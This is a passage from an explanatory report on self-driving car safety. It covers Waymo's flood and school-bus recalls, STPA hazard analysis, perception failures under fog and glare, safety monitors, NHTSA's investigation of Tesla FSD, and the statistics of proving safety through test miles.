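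The rate of one failure in 1,250 miles does not describe openpilot on the road. The simulator had no radar, which most cars with openpilot used at the time, and the study left out the driver-monitoring system. The software also dates from 2019. The failure mechanism is a more lasting result than the rate, because any planner that receives estimates can misuse them in this way.

### Slowing down for a flood

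On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross "and proceeded at reduced speed", according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Waymo recalled the software of all 3,791 of its driverless cars and described the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop for such water on faster roads.

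Perception worked correctly here, so the fault lay in what the car did next. It could still have been a bug, if the design required a stop and the code failed to carry it out. Waymo left the cause field in its report blank. The scope of the recall suggests a logical error, because it covers two generations of the driving system and goes back to March 2022, and a coding mistake would more probably have come with a single release.

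A rule to slow down without stopping isn't absurd. Most water on a road is shallow, and a car that stops dead on a fast road may be hit from behind. If *p* is the probability that the water is too deep, stopping is the better choice when

*p* × (harm of entering deep water) > (1 − *p*) × (harm of a needless stop).

If entering deep water is 20 times as harmful as a needless stop, the car should stop once *p*, the probability of deep water, exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. If the designers consider a needless stop four times as dangerous on a fast road, the threshold there rises to 1/6, or about 17%. A car that estimates *p* at 10% would then stop on a side street but keep driving on a faster road. That would fit the pattern in the recall, although Waymo has not published its reasoning. The calculation would also be flawed, because it ignores the greater danger of deep water at higher speed.

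Waymo's immediate response did not change this decision. On the day of the incident, the company used weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive, and said it was still developing the final remedy. When it acknowledged the recall, NHTSA (2026) told Waymo to describe that remedy in an amended report.

Narrowing the operational design domain helps only if the company knows in time that conditions fall outside it. On 20 May a storm flooded streets in Atlanta. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports that a Waymo car got stuck before the weather service had issued any flood warning and before Waymo's own triggers had taken effect. A journalist whose ride got stuck three times that day recalls in AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) that the car entered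 one flooded road at normal speed. If so, the cause may have been different from the one in San Antonio, because a car that had detected the water should at least have slowed. Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about how a car would respond to a burst water main, which no weather alert would announce.

Within days the company had suspended service in six cities, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). Flooding caused trouble again on 18 November, when several of its taxis got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco and held up traffic. Waymo paused service there too, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). It is not publicly known whether those cars detected the water first.

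### Two rules and a school bus

The school-bus recall is a clearer case of a logical error, because Waymo described the rules involved. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, and stay stopped until it has finished loading. Waymo's cars followed this rule, but they also followed a rule to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the way.

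Each rule is reasonable, but they were prioritized in the wrong order. This mistake had done no known harm until Waymo released new software dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car as being in the way when it should have stayed put. The wrong priority was a dormant fault, and the change to prediction activated it. Tests of the new prediction software alone might have shown it to be better than the old version on every measure.

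Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September. Its engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such incidents, and the company installed new software in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The cars were no longer to put clearing the way above waiting for the bus. (In a later recall over motorway construction zones, Waymo again mentioned inappropriate priorities, this time alongside a failure to recognize the zones.)

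The incidents continued. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from the Texas school district to Waymo, counts 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, including five after a reassuring letter from Waymo on 5 November. Some of the cars in those five incidents may not yet have had the new software, since the installation took 12 days. But most of the incidents in NHTSA's investigation occurred after Waymo finished the update on 17 November 2025, so on 6 November 2026 the agency opened a formal query into whether the remedy had worked.

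This does not prove that the repair failed. The faulty behaviour had been widespread for about nine weeks before the update was complete, and some 35 school weeks passed between the update and the query. Even if the weekly number of incidents had fallen by 70% after the update, most of them would still have come after it. Waymo said it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Incidents can occur without citations, but the lack of citations suggests that things improved.

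At least one later incident seems to have had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was loading children. It prompted a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars, to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the source of this account, gives preliminary findings and does not yet name a cause. The wrong answer was a human error, but it may also be a logical error if the design lets one wrong answer release a car that has already stopped for a bus. Changing the order of priority between two driving rules would not have fixed that.

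Waymo argues that its cars handle school buses better than people do. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, its chief safety officer says that the cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week, that none of the events under investigation involved a collision, and that human drivers in Austin commit more than 10,000 violations a year. But human drivers also encounter far more school buses than Waymo's cars do, so a fair comparison needs the number of violations per encounter. Even if Waymo's cars had the lower rate, the priority rule would still have been wrong.

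### Hazard analysis in four steps

Engineers need to find such conflicts before the cars encounter them. One method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It treats an accident as a loss of control, which can happen even when nothing has broken. The school-bus case shows, in hindsight, how the method works.

The analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the loss is an injured child, and the hazard is a car moving past a bus while children may be crossing. The resulting safety constraint is that the car must stop for the bus and stay stopped until the bus's lights are off and its arm is in.

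They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what information comes back. The planner commands the brakes. Perception gives the planner the positions of the bus and its stop arm, and prediction gives it the bus's likely behavior. The remote assistant can send answers to the planner. Above them, the company's engineers change the software and receive reports from the road.

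Next, they take each command and ask how it could be unsafe. STPA uses four standard possibilities, which for the command "stop and wait" might look like this:

| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The planner does not give it when it should | The car drives past the extended stop arm. |
| The planner gives it when it is dangerous | The car stops abruptly for a bus across a divided road, where no stop is required, and a lorry is close behind. |
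| The planner gives it too early or too late | The car starts braking too late and stops beside the bus. |
| The planner ends it too soon or keeps it up too long | The car stops, then drives on while the arm is still out. |

In the last step, the analysts look for how each of these could happen. A car might drive on too soon because the camera misses the stop arm, a bug resets a timer, the remote assistant gives a wrong answer, or another rule requires the planner to clear the way. Only the last is a conflict between rules. The analysts find it by asking what else could end the command even when every component works. It leads to a stricter requirement that no other driving goal may release the car while the bus is signalling. The remote assistant needs a requirement too, perhaps that a second person confirm any "No" while the car's cameras still show a stop arm.

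STPA gives no probabilities, and its results depend on who takes part in the analysis. Conrad and Schildbach discuss a study that applied it to a lane-keeping assistant, and they doubt that all the triggering conditions it lists meet the ISO 21448 definition. An analysis can also go out of date when software changes. Waymo's cars already had the rule about priority vehicles when they received the new prediction software, so a team would have had to repeat the last step of STPA even for unchanged rules.

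### Driving without written rules

Waymo could identify the rule that was wrong and change its priority. An end-to-end model may have no such rule, only weights that training has adjusted to produce good driving. In that case, even a perfect checker would have no rules to check line by line. *What's Really Different with AI?* proposes writing the specification for the behaviour of the whole car instead. "Stay behind a school bus while its stop arm is out" is a meaningful requirement whether the behaviour comes from a programmer or a training run.

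End-to-end models learn in training the assumptions that engineers used to write as rules. Many learn by imitating human drivers, so whoever selects the recordings decides what counts as normal. In the Austin incident of 12 January, NTSB investigators counted six vehicles that passed the bus, and only Waymo's had no human driver. A model trained on unfiltered recordings of that street would learn that people drive past stop arms, even if its training code had no bugs and it imitated the drivers very well.

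Models that learn from a reward can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose the designers subtract one point for each second of delay and a large penalty for hitting a person, but forget to penalize passing a stopped school bus. If waiting for the bus takes 40 seconds and driving past it carries a 1-in-100,000 chance of hitting a child, waiting gives a higher expected reward only if the penalty for hitting a person exceeds 40 × 100,000, or four million points. A penalty of one million may have seemed enormous to the designers, but it leads the model to drive past, just as if they had written a rule allowing it.

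A learned model may also avoid some logical errors. Careful drivers slow down beside parked vans, and a model can learn this from recordings of them even if no engineer has thought of hidden pedestrians. Uber's designers had to account explicitly for people who cross the road away from a crossing, whereas ordinary recordings of city traffic include many such people. Learning from recordings helps in situations that are common in the data, but it helps less with a flooded 40 mph road, which few of the recorded drivers will have encountered.

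Logical errors are hard to distinguish from other failures in an end-to-end system. If a car driven by an end-to-end network passes a stopped school bus, the designers may have chosen the wrong recordings or rewards (a logical error), somebody may have mislabelled the stop arms (an implementation bug), or the network may have failed to learn what good data showed it (a performance insufficiency). Engineers can't tell which from the network's weights. They can correct the suspected cause, retrain the network and see whether the behaviour changes, but retraining may alter other behaviour, so they have to retest the rest of the car's driving.

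*What's Really Different with AI?* proposes that developers label hidden areas in the training data. An inspector can check that the labels are there, but their presence doesn't guarantee that the car will slow down. The paper also points out that ISO/PAS 8800 asks for a traceable link between the safety of the whole car and that of its learned parts but doesn't give a specific method for making one.

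Developers can also add a safety monitor that overrides a learned planner when it would break one of a few written rules. A rule against passing a school bus's extended stop arm would be short and easy to inspect, but the monitor would need a component that reliably detects stop arms. Developers would also have to decide in advance which rule takes priority when two conflict, such as when an ambulance comes up behind the waiting car.

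## Degraded sensing and changed surroundings

Fog, low sun, rain or dirt on a lens can hide a school bus's stop arm from a car's cameras, and in a new city the buses may have a colour or shape that never appeared in the training data. Nothing has broken in these cases, and the code and rules may be sound. Many of these conditions, such as low sun, are common.

### Poor images and unfamiliar ones

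Distribution shift is a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it receives in use. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) defines it more narrowly, as a change in the mix of inputs while the rule that gives each input its correct label stays the same. Suppose a network detects 98% of pedestrians in clear air and 70% in fog. If 1% of the test images are foggy, it scores 97.7%. In a coastal city where 20% of the images are foggy, it scores 92.4% and misses pedestrians at more than three times the rate measured in the test.

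Corrupted images and unfamiliar content need different fixes, although Ferreira and colleagues treat corruption as one form of distribution shift. Corruption removes information, whereas a sharp photograph of a delivery tricycle contains everything a person needs to recognize it, even if the training data had no tricycles. Adding tricycle images to the training data should fix that gap. Training on foggy images also helps a system detect pedestrians who are still faintly visible, but no training can recover a pedestrian whom glare has erased from the picture. Better image processing doesn't help with unfamiliar content. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector trained in summer and then used on people in winter clothes, where neither noise removal nor a backup camera would help.

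Sometimes none of the categories a network can choose from fits the object. Cityscapes, a widely used set of labelled street scenes, has no category for dogs, so a network trained on it has to classify a dog as something else.

Edge cases differ from all of these because the situation itself is difficult. They can occur in perfect light, in a familiar city, with objects the network detects reliably. An overturned lorry is a borderline case. Ferreira and colleagues count it as a shift because training images show lorries upright, but it is also a rare event.

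### From blurred photographs to simulated junctions

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) set the pattern for early tests in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, including fog, snow, motion blur and noise, to a standard set of photographs at five levels of severity. ResNet-50, the classifier in the bit-flip experiments, labels about 76% of the clean photographs correctly but only about 39% of the corrupted ones. Michaelis and colleagues (2019) ran similar tests on object detectors in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, and the detectors kept as little as 30% to 60% of their original performance.

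Later networks have done much better on such tests, so these figures are out of date. Software added the fog, which, unlike real fog, doesn't thicken with distance or scatter headlights. The tests also measure performance on individual images, not driving.

Some newer driving systems include a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text and answers in words. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 of these models on 20,498 questions about driving scenes. The 17 test settings included clean images, corrupted images and no image. The models often gave plausible answers even when the image was degraded or missing, by drawing on general knowledge and cues in the text. A score that barely falls in fog may therefore be a sign that the model isn't relying on the image. For example, if most cars in the test go straight on, a model that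 always answers "straight on" will score the same with or without the image.

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) studies which perception errors matter on the road by altering the information that perception passes to the car's planning and control software, instead of altering images. The paper calls these false perceptions hallucinations. Its example is a real camera system that displayed an insect on the lens as a giant fly beside the car. Because the method starts from the false perception, it works for any combination of sensors and networks. It can also add objects that do not exist, whereas some earlier methods could only distort objects already in the scene.

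One study ran 18,356 simulations of a car crossing a junction without traffic lights and injected errors into 9,661 of them. Five kinds of error significantly raised the odds of a collision: missed objects, a blind region, phantom objects, delayed information, and a drift in the angle at which objects appeared. A linear drift in position brought the car closer to other vehicles but did not cause a statistically significant rise in collisions.

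Phantom objects can be dangerous, although engineers often regard false detections as a nuisance and worry more about missed objects. A car that brakes for nothing in the middle of a junction may stop in the path of cross traffic. But the study covers only one type of junction, and position errors that were fairly harmless there might matter more when the car is passing a cyclist in a narrow lane.

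### Confidence and calibration

A network usually attaches a score to each output, and it would be convenient if the score fell whenever the input was poor. Often it doesn't. Most classifiers turn their raw scores *z* into something like probabilities with a function called softmax:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the categories. Suppose the only categories are person, car and cyclist, and a dog produces raw scores of 5, 2 and 1. The network then reports a person with 94% confidence. The figure means only that "person" beat the two alternatives, since the probabilities must add up to 100% and none of them can go to "something else".

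Training makes this worse because the usual loss keeps falling as confidence in the correct label approaches 100%, which pushes the raw scores further apart even after the network gets its training examples right. Doubling the scores for the dog to 10, 4 and 2 would leave the ranking unchanged but raise the confidence to 99.7%. The training examples also don't directly limit confidence on images unlike any of them.

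Calibration is how closely a network's confidence matches its accuracy. In a perfectly calibrated network, 90% of the outputs with 90% confidence are correct. If a network reports 1,000 pedestrians at 90% confidence and only 700 are real, its confidence is 20 percentage points too high. A planner that used these scores uncorrected would estimate 100 false reports instead of the actual 300.

Engineers can correct this overconfidence after training by dividing the network's raw scores by a constant, called the temperature, which they choose using images held back from training. With two categories, a temperature of about 2.6 turns 90% into 70% without changing which category wins. The correction holds only for conditions like those in the held-back images. If those images were all taken in sunshine and the network was well calibrated on them, engineers would choose a temperature of 1, which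 changes nothing, and the network would still be overconfident in fog.

Calibration corrects the confidence scores of the objects a detector reports, so even good calibration doesn't help when the detector misses a pedestrian entirely.

### How a safety monitor works

Engineers can't rely on the network's own score, so they add a safety monitor, which first needs a requirement it can check. Ferreira and colleagues describe an industrial robot that must not hit anyone. Its monitor can compare the robot's braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle, without identifying the obstacle. But a car that stopped for every object would be useless in traffic, and the laser signal alone doesn't distinguish a pedestrian from a moving vehicle. A car's monitor therefore has to check whether the perception network is working properly.

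One method looks for unfamiliar inputs. Engineers record the activations that training images produce in one of the network's later layers, and a monitor measures how far each new frame's activations are from the recorded ones. If a unit averaged 4.0 in training with a standard deviation of 0.5, a value of 6.5 is five standard deviations from the average. The monitor combines the distances for many units and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold.

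However, a network does not always fail on unfamiliar images, and it can fail on familiar ones. It may easily detect a car in a colour missing from its training data, yet miss a pedestrian in a dark coat who resembles hundreds in that data. Ferreira and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should judge monitors by how many of the network's errors they catch, rather than how many unfamiliar images they flag.

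Another method estimates uncertainty by running several separately trained networks on the same frame. If five networks give probabilities of 90%, 85%, 60%, 20% and 10% that a pedestrian is present, the spread is a better warning than the 53% average. But if all five were trained on the same sunny recordings, they can agree on a wrong answer.

The monitor can also check for consistency between sensors. If radar reports a stationary object 60 metres ahead and the camera network reports an empty lane, at least one of them is wrong, and the car can slow down before the software determines which. The monitor can check for consistency over time too, since a van that was 40 metres ahead cannot have vanished 50 milliseconds later.

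The safe response to an alarm depends on its cause. The car can wash a dirty lens or switch to a backup sensor, and in fog it can slow down. With the half-second reaction and braking rate assumed for the parked van, a car that detects obstacles at 80 metres can stop in time from speeds up to 63 mph. If fog cuts that distance to 30 metres, the limit drops to 36 mph. For an object outside the network's categories, Ferreira and colleagues advise against any response that relies on getting a better estimate later.

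A supervised car can also alert its driver, but a driverless car may have to stop, which is unsafe in a traffic lane in fog.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

The most important public case of a monitor whose reliability is in doubt involves Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Level 2 system that relies only on cameras to detect the road ahead. When Tesla began to remove radar in mid-2021, it introduced software called degradation detection, which is supposed to recognize when poor visibility has impaired the cameras and warn the driver.

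NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation in October 2024 after four reported crashes. On 18 March 2026, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers 3,203,754 vehicles and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. The agency was examining six more incidents.

NHTSA's main concern is the timing of alerts. In the crashes it reviewed, the software either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. The agency found more crashes in similar conditions through Tesla's responses, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

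A car at 65 mph covers roughly 29 metres per second. If the driver takes three seconds to understand an alert and start braking, and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs about 158 metres to stop. The alert must therefore come more than five seconds before the car would reach a stationary obstacle. In thick fog or strong glare, the cameras may not pick up the obstacle at that distance, so the fog or glare itself has to trigger the alert, before any detection goes wrong.

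The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to degradation detection the next day. According to Tesla's own analysis, had the update been installed, it might have affected only three of the nine crashes, without necessarily preventing them. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The count of nine may also be too low, because Tesla said limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently.

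Tesla made a stronger claim about the cameras themselves in April 2025, saying that "direct photon-counting" eliminated the degradation caused by glare. NHTSA recorded this claim when it closed the preliminary phase. Better use of raw sensor readings could recover some detail, but not from pixels that sunlight has driven to their maximum value, and it would not let the cameras see through dust. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, NHTSA asks for the test results and a list of the cars that have the feature.

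The letter also asks Tesla for the times between an obstruction's first appearance, its detection, the alert and the handover to the driver. Those intervals would answer much of the central question. It also asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust Tesla used to train and test two versions of its "Vision Failsafe". From these requests, the monitor appears to be a trained classifier itself. If so, distribution shift can affect both the monitor and the network it checks.

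Tesla's detailed defence is not public. Tesla argued in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) that publishing its first response would help competitors and let "nefarious actors" smear the brand. A later response was entirely confidential, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of them to 23 September. The investigation was still under way in October, and NHTSA had announced no recall by early December.

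A supervising driver can see the fog but not how well the cameras are working in it, and so may not know to take over without an alert. Tesla's public statements have also encouraged drivers to trust the system. In its letter, NHTSA quotes the company as saying that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". The agency thinks drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

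Tesla began releasing FSD v15 in November 2026. Sözcü's *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı* reports that the software is meant to adapt better to bad weather, and that Tesla credits a new visual component with a 25-fold improvement in safety-critical interventions. Tesla did not explain how it calculated the figure. The release also loosens attention monitoring in the faster driving profiles, which could leave some drivers less ready for a late warning.

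### Missed alarms and false alarms

Tesla could make its monitor more sensitive by lowering the threshold for an alert, but false alarms would increase. Suppose that something impairs the cameras in one minute out of every 1,000. In 100,000 minutes of driving, or about 1,670 hours, there are 100 impaired minutes and 99,900 clear ones. Three illustrative thresholds might give these results:

| Threshold | Impaired minutes caught | Impaired minutes missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
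|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 1 | 1,998 | 5% |
| Medium | 90 | 10 | 200 | 31% |
| High | 60 | 40 | 10 | 86% |

The low threshold raises a false alarm in 2% of clear minutes, but 95% of its alarms are false because clear minutes are far more common than impaired ones. Moving from the medium threshold to the low one detects nine more impaired minutes and adds about 1,800 false alarms. The change is worthwhile only if missing an impaired minute does at least 200 times as much harm as a false alarm.

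Drivers also get used to false alarms. If they respond to 95% of correct alerts at the medium threshold, the monitor protects them in about 86 impaired minutes. The low threshold makes the monitor more sensitive, but if more than one false alarm an hour leads drivers to respond to only half of the correct alerts, it would protect them in only about 50 impaired minutes and so be more dangerous than the medium threshold.

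This could explain why, in 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, a change NHTSA has asked it to justify. A quieter alert makes false alarms less annoying, but a driver who is looking elsewhere may miss a real warning. NHTSA has also asked what Tesla did to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes led the system to miss more real hazards.

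From 2022, NHTSA investigated complaints of false alarms in which some Teslas suddenly lost 10 to 20 mph at motorway speeds with nothing ahead. *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* reports that complaints rose after the company dropped radar, but they also rose after news of a related recall, so publicity may explain part of the increase. After Tesla updated its software, incidents fell from 45 in 2024 to 19 in 2025 and three in the first part of 2026. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) says NHTSA closed the case in July because the demonstrated hazard was low.

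That supports accepting more false alarms in exchange for fewer missed detections, at least when a false alarm causes only a brief slowdown on a motorway. Simulations by Nascimento and colleagues suggest that this trade-off may not be justified for phantom objects at junctions.

### Cameras alone, or with radar and lidar

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has given two main reasons for using only cameras. He argued that cameras and neural networks should be able to drive because people drive with their eyes and brains, and that radar added more noise than useful information once the camera network had become good enough. Cameras do supply much that radar can't, such as colours, lane markings and the text on signs. Radar can also produce false reflections and misread objects, as Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* points out, and engineers have to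 combine it carefully with the other sensors.

Supporters of radar reply that a car need not share the limits of human vision. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* asks why a designer would give up a sensor that works when people can't see. Radio waves pass through fog and dust far better than visible light, and radar measures distance and speed directly. Lidar has its own light source, so it works in darkness, but fog and dust scatter its laser pulses too.

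The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes private messages in which Musk wrote that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said that no such radar existed. Electrek's editor replied that it did, and Musk did not answer that point. The remaining disagreement is about whether the available radar is good enough, which depends partly on how the software uses it.

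Suppose that in glare a camera misses 20% of obstacles and a radar misses 10%, independently of each other. The camera raises one false alarm per 1,000 miles, and the radar raises four.

| When the car brakes | Obstacles missed in glare | False alarms per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| The camera detects something | 20% | 1 |
| Either sensor detects something | 2% | about 5 |
| Both sensors detect something | 28% | almost none |

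Musk's claim that radar can make a car less safe is true of the last rule, which misses more obstacles than the camera alone. Braking when either sensor detects something cuts misses by 90% but causes five times as many false alarms, in both clear weather and glare. A better design would rely on the camera in clear conditions and let either sensor trigger the brakes in glare. If glare affects one mile in 1,000, the average number of false alarms hardly changes. But this design works only if the car detects the glare in time, and NHTSA doubts that Tesla's software can.

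Tesla may have studied the question itself. During the preliminary investigation, it gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", and the July letter requests the tests and discussions behind it. Electrek infers from the title that Tesla knew cameras alone were less safe. But the document's contents aren't public, and Playtech notes that the title could be ironic or refer to one narrow technical case.

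Most of the affected cars could not easily return to using radar. Jalopnik notes that Tesla could in theory reactivate the radar in older cars, but those built without it would probably have to rely on another software update. Such an update could warn drivers earlier, slow the car when visibility drops, or prevent the system from engaging in fog. Each of these changes would restrict some of the driving Tesla advertises, and all of them depend on a monitor that can recognize poor visibility through the same cameras.

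## Rare edge cases

An edge case is a rare situation, or a rare combination of ordinary ones, that the system handles wrongly. Rare situations can arise even when a car's cameras are clean and it has driven the same streets many times. For example, a mattress may slide off a lorry, or a traffic officer may wave the car forward and then disappear behind a bus.

Some engineers call a situation an edge case when one condition, such as darkness, reaches its limit, and a corner case when two do, such as darkness and speed. Few writers keep to this distinction. *Bringing Engineering Rigor to Deep Learning* (2019), an overview of five tools for testing networks, uses "corner case" broadly, for inputs whose errors a randomly selected test set is not designed to reveal.

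### Rare, hard and unforeseen

People also use "edge case" for situations that are hard or that nobody foresaw, whether or not they are rare. A horse on a motorway, for example, is rare, but a car that brakes for any large object will cope with it. Stopped school buses are common and have proved hard for robotaxis to handle. Tech Brew (2026) points out that many robotaxi mishaps, including those with school buses, don't count as edge cases because the situations occur fairly often. Pedestrians in cities often cross the road away from a crossing, but Uber's design made no provision for this.

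The remedy depends on whether a situation is rare, hard or unforeseen. If it is merely rare, developers can collect or simulate more examples of it. If it is hard, they may already have plenty of examples and need a better design. If nobody has thought of it, they first have to find it, and until then the car depends on a general precaution, such as slowing down when a safety monitor flags an unfamiliar input. Calling a failure an "edge case" also affects blame, because the term suggests that no reasonable company would have been ready for it.

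ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas by whether the developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) lists these areas. The examples here use the pedestrian and the van.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: she waits on the pavement in full view. | Area 2: she may step out from behind the van, and the car passes too fast. |
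| **Unknown** | Area 4: she is on stilts, which no developer considered, and the car stops anyway. | Area 3: she is carrying a large mirror, which no developer considered, and the car doesn't detect her. |

Engineers reduce the risk from the known hazardous scenarios in Area 2 by changing the design or restricting where the car drives. They have to discover the unknown hazardous scenarios in Area 3 first, which moves those scenarios to Area 2. The areas are defined by whether a scenario is known and whether it is hazardous, not by how often it occurs, so an unknown hazard can be common. A scenario that one company tests routinely may also be unknown to another.

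### How many miles are enough

The obvious way to find unknown hazards is to drive and see what happens. Suppose a car has the same small probability *p* of a failure in every mile. The probability that it drives *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is so large that this probability is below 5%, a clean record would be a surprise, so engineers can rule out such values with 95% confidence. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives

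*p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the rule of three. After a million miles without a failure, the failure rate is probably below three per million miles.

In a set of slides, Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specializes in self-driving car safety, uses the 2019 US rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles (Koopman, 2023). To show that it does no worse, a self-driving car would have to drive about 273 million miles without a death. The US rate rose to nearly 1.4 in 2021 and was back to about 1.2 in 2024. At the 2024 rate, the car would have to drive 250 million miles without a death.

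In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Cars twice as safe as human drivers could still fail this test, because they would cause 1.5 deaths on average over that distance and have only a 22% chance of causing none.

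Estimating the death rate takes much longer than putting an upper bound on it. To get within 20% of the true rate with 95% confidence, a tester would have to observe about 96 deaths, because (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the 100 cars.

A participant in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, asked why anyone would use only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour on 250 days a year at the same speed, they would cover the distance in 14 years. Koopman (2025) replied that the calculation has other problems. Any software update or change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience. With weekly updates, the software would go through more than 700 versions in those 14 years. The human rate is also hard to determine because it varies with the driver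 and the conditions.

Jonathan Slotkin argued in the New York Times in 2025 that Waymo's results, after roughly 100 million miles without a human driver, resembled those of a clinical trial stopped early because the treatment works. CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025) disputes this. Whether 100 million miles is enough depends on the outcome being compared. At the 2019 rate, human drivers would cause an average of 1.1 deaths over that distance and have a one-in-three chance of causing none, so even a perfect record would prove little about deaths. But there were about 76 injuries for every death that year, or some 83 per 100 million miles. A fleet with 20 injuries over the same distance would clearly have done better, provided the comparison was fair. *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* explains that a fair comparison is difficult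 because the human figures include old cars and bad conditions, while robotaxis are new and have extensive safety equipment.

A good injury record doesn't show how well a self-driving car handles the rarest situations, which may also be the deadliest. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares a severe crash to a lottery jackpot, which a sample of tickets is unlikely to include even though it matters more than any prize in the sample.

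### The heavy tail

Developers test self-driving cars on the road, fix the failures they find, and test again. Koopman argued in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that this process may never make a car safe enough if surprises follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a large share of surprises come from kinds that are each very rare.

Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of surprise, and a car encounters each kind once per 100 million miles. Together they occur once per 10,000 miles. In the first million miles, the car encounters about 100 surprises, nearly all of different kinds, and the developers fix them all. This removes only 1% of the problem, so the car still encounters a surprise about once per 10,100 miles.

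The outcome is very different if the same number of surprises come from ten kinds, each of which occurs once per 100,000 miles. This comparison assumes that developers fix each kind perfectly the first time they meet it:

| Miles driven | Average distance between surprises, ten common kinds | Average distance between surprises, 10,000 rare kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 miles | 10,000 miles |
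| 1 million | almost certainly no surprises left | 10,100 miles |
| 100 million | no surprises left | 27,000 miles |
| 300 million | no surprises left | 200,000 miles |

Two self-driving cars can look equally safe at first even if one faces ten common kinds of surprise and the other faces 10,000 rare ones. Developers can tell which situation they are in by checking how many surprises have occurred only once. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, showed that the share of observations whose kind has been seen exactly once estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. With 10,000 rare kinds, about 99 of the first 100 surprises would be the only ones of their kind, so the next would probably be new too. With ten common kinds, almost all of the first 100 surprises would be of a kind seen more than once.

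The argument assumes that each repair fixes only one kind of surprise. Koopman accepts that developers can do better by using road data to imagine whole classes of unusual situations. If each of the first 100 repairs also fixed 49 related kinds, they would remove half of the surprises instead of 1%. But new kinds of surprise also appear as roads change. The figure of 10,000 kinds is an illustration, and nobody has published a count for a real fleet, so it is still unknown how heavy the tail is.

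### The curse of rarity

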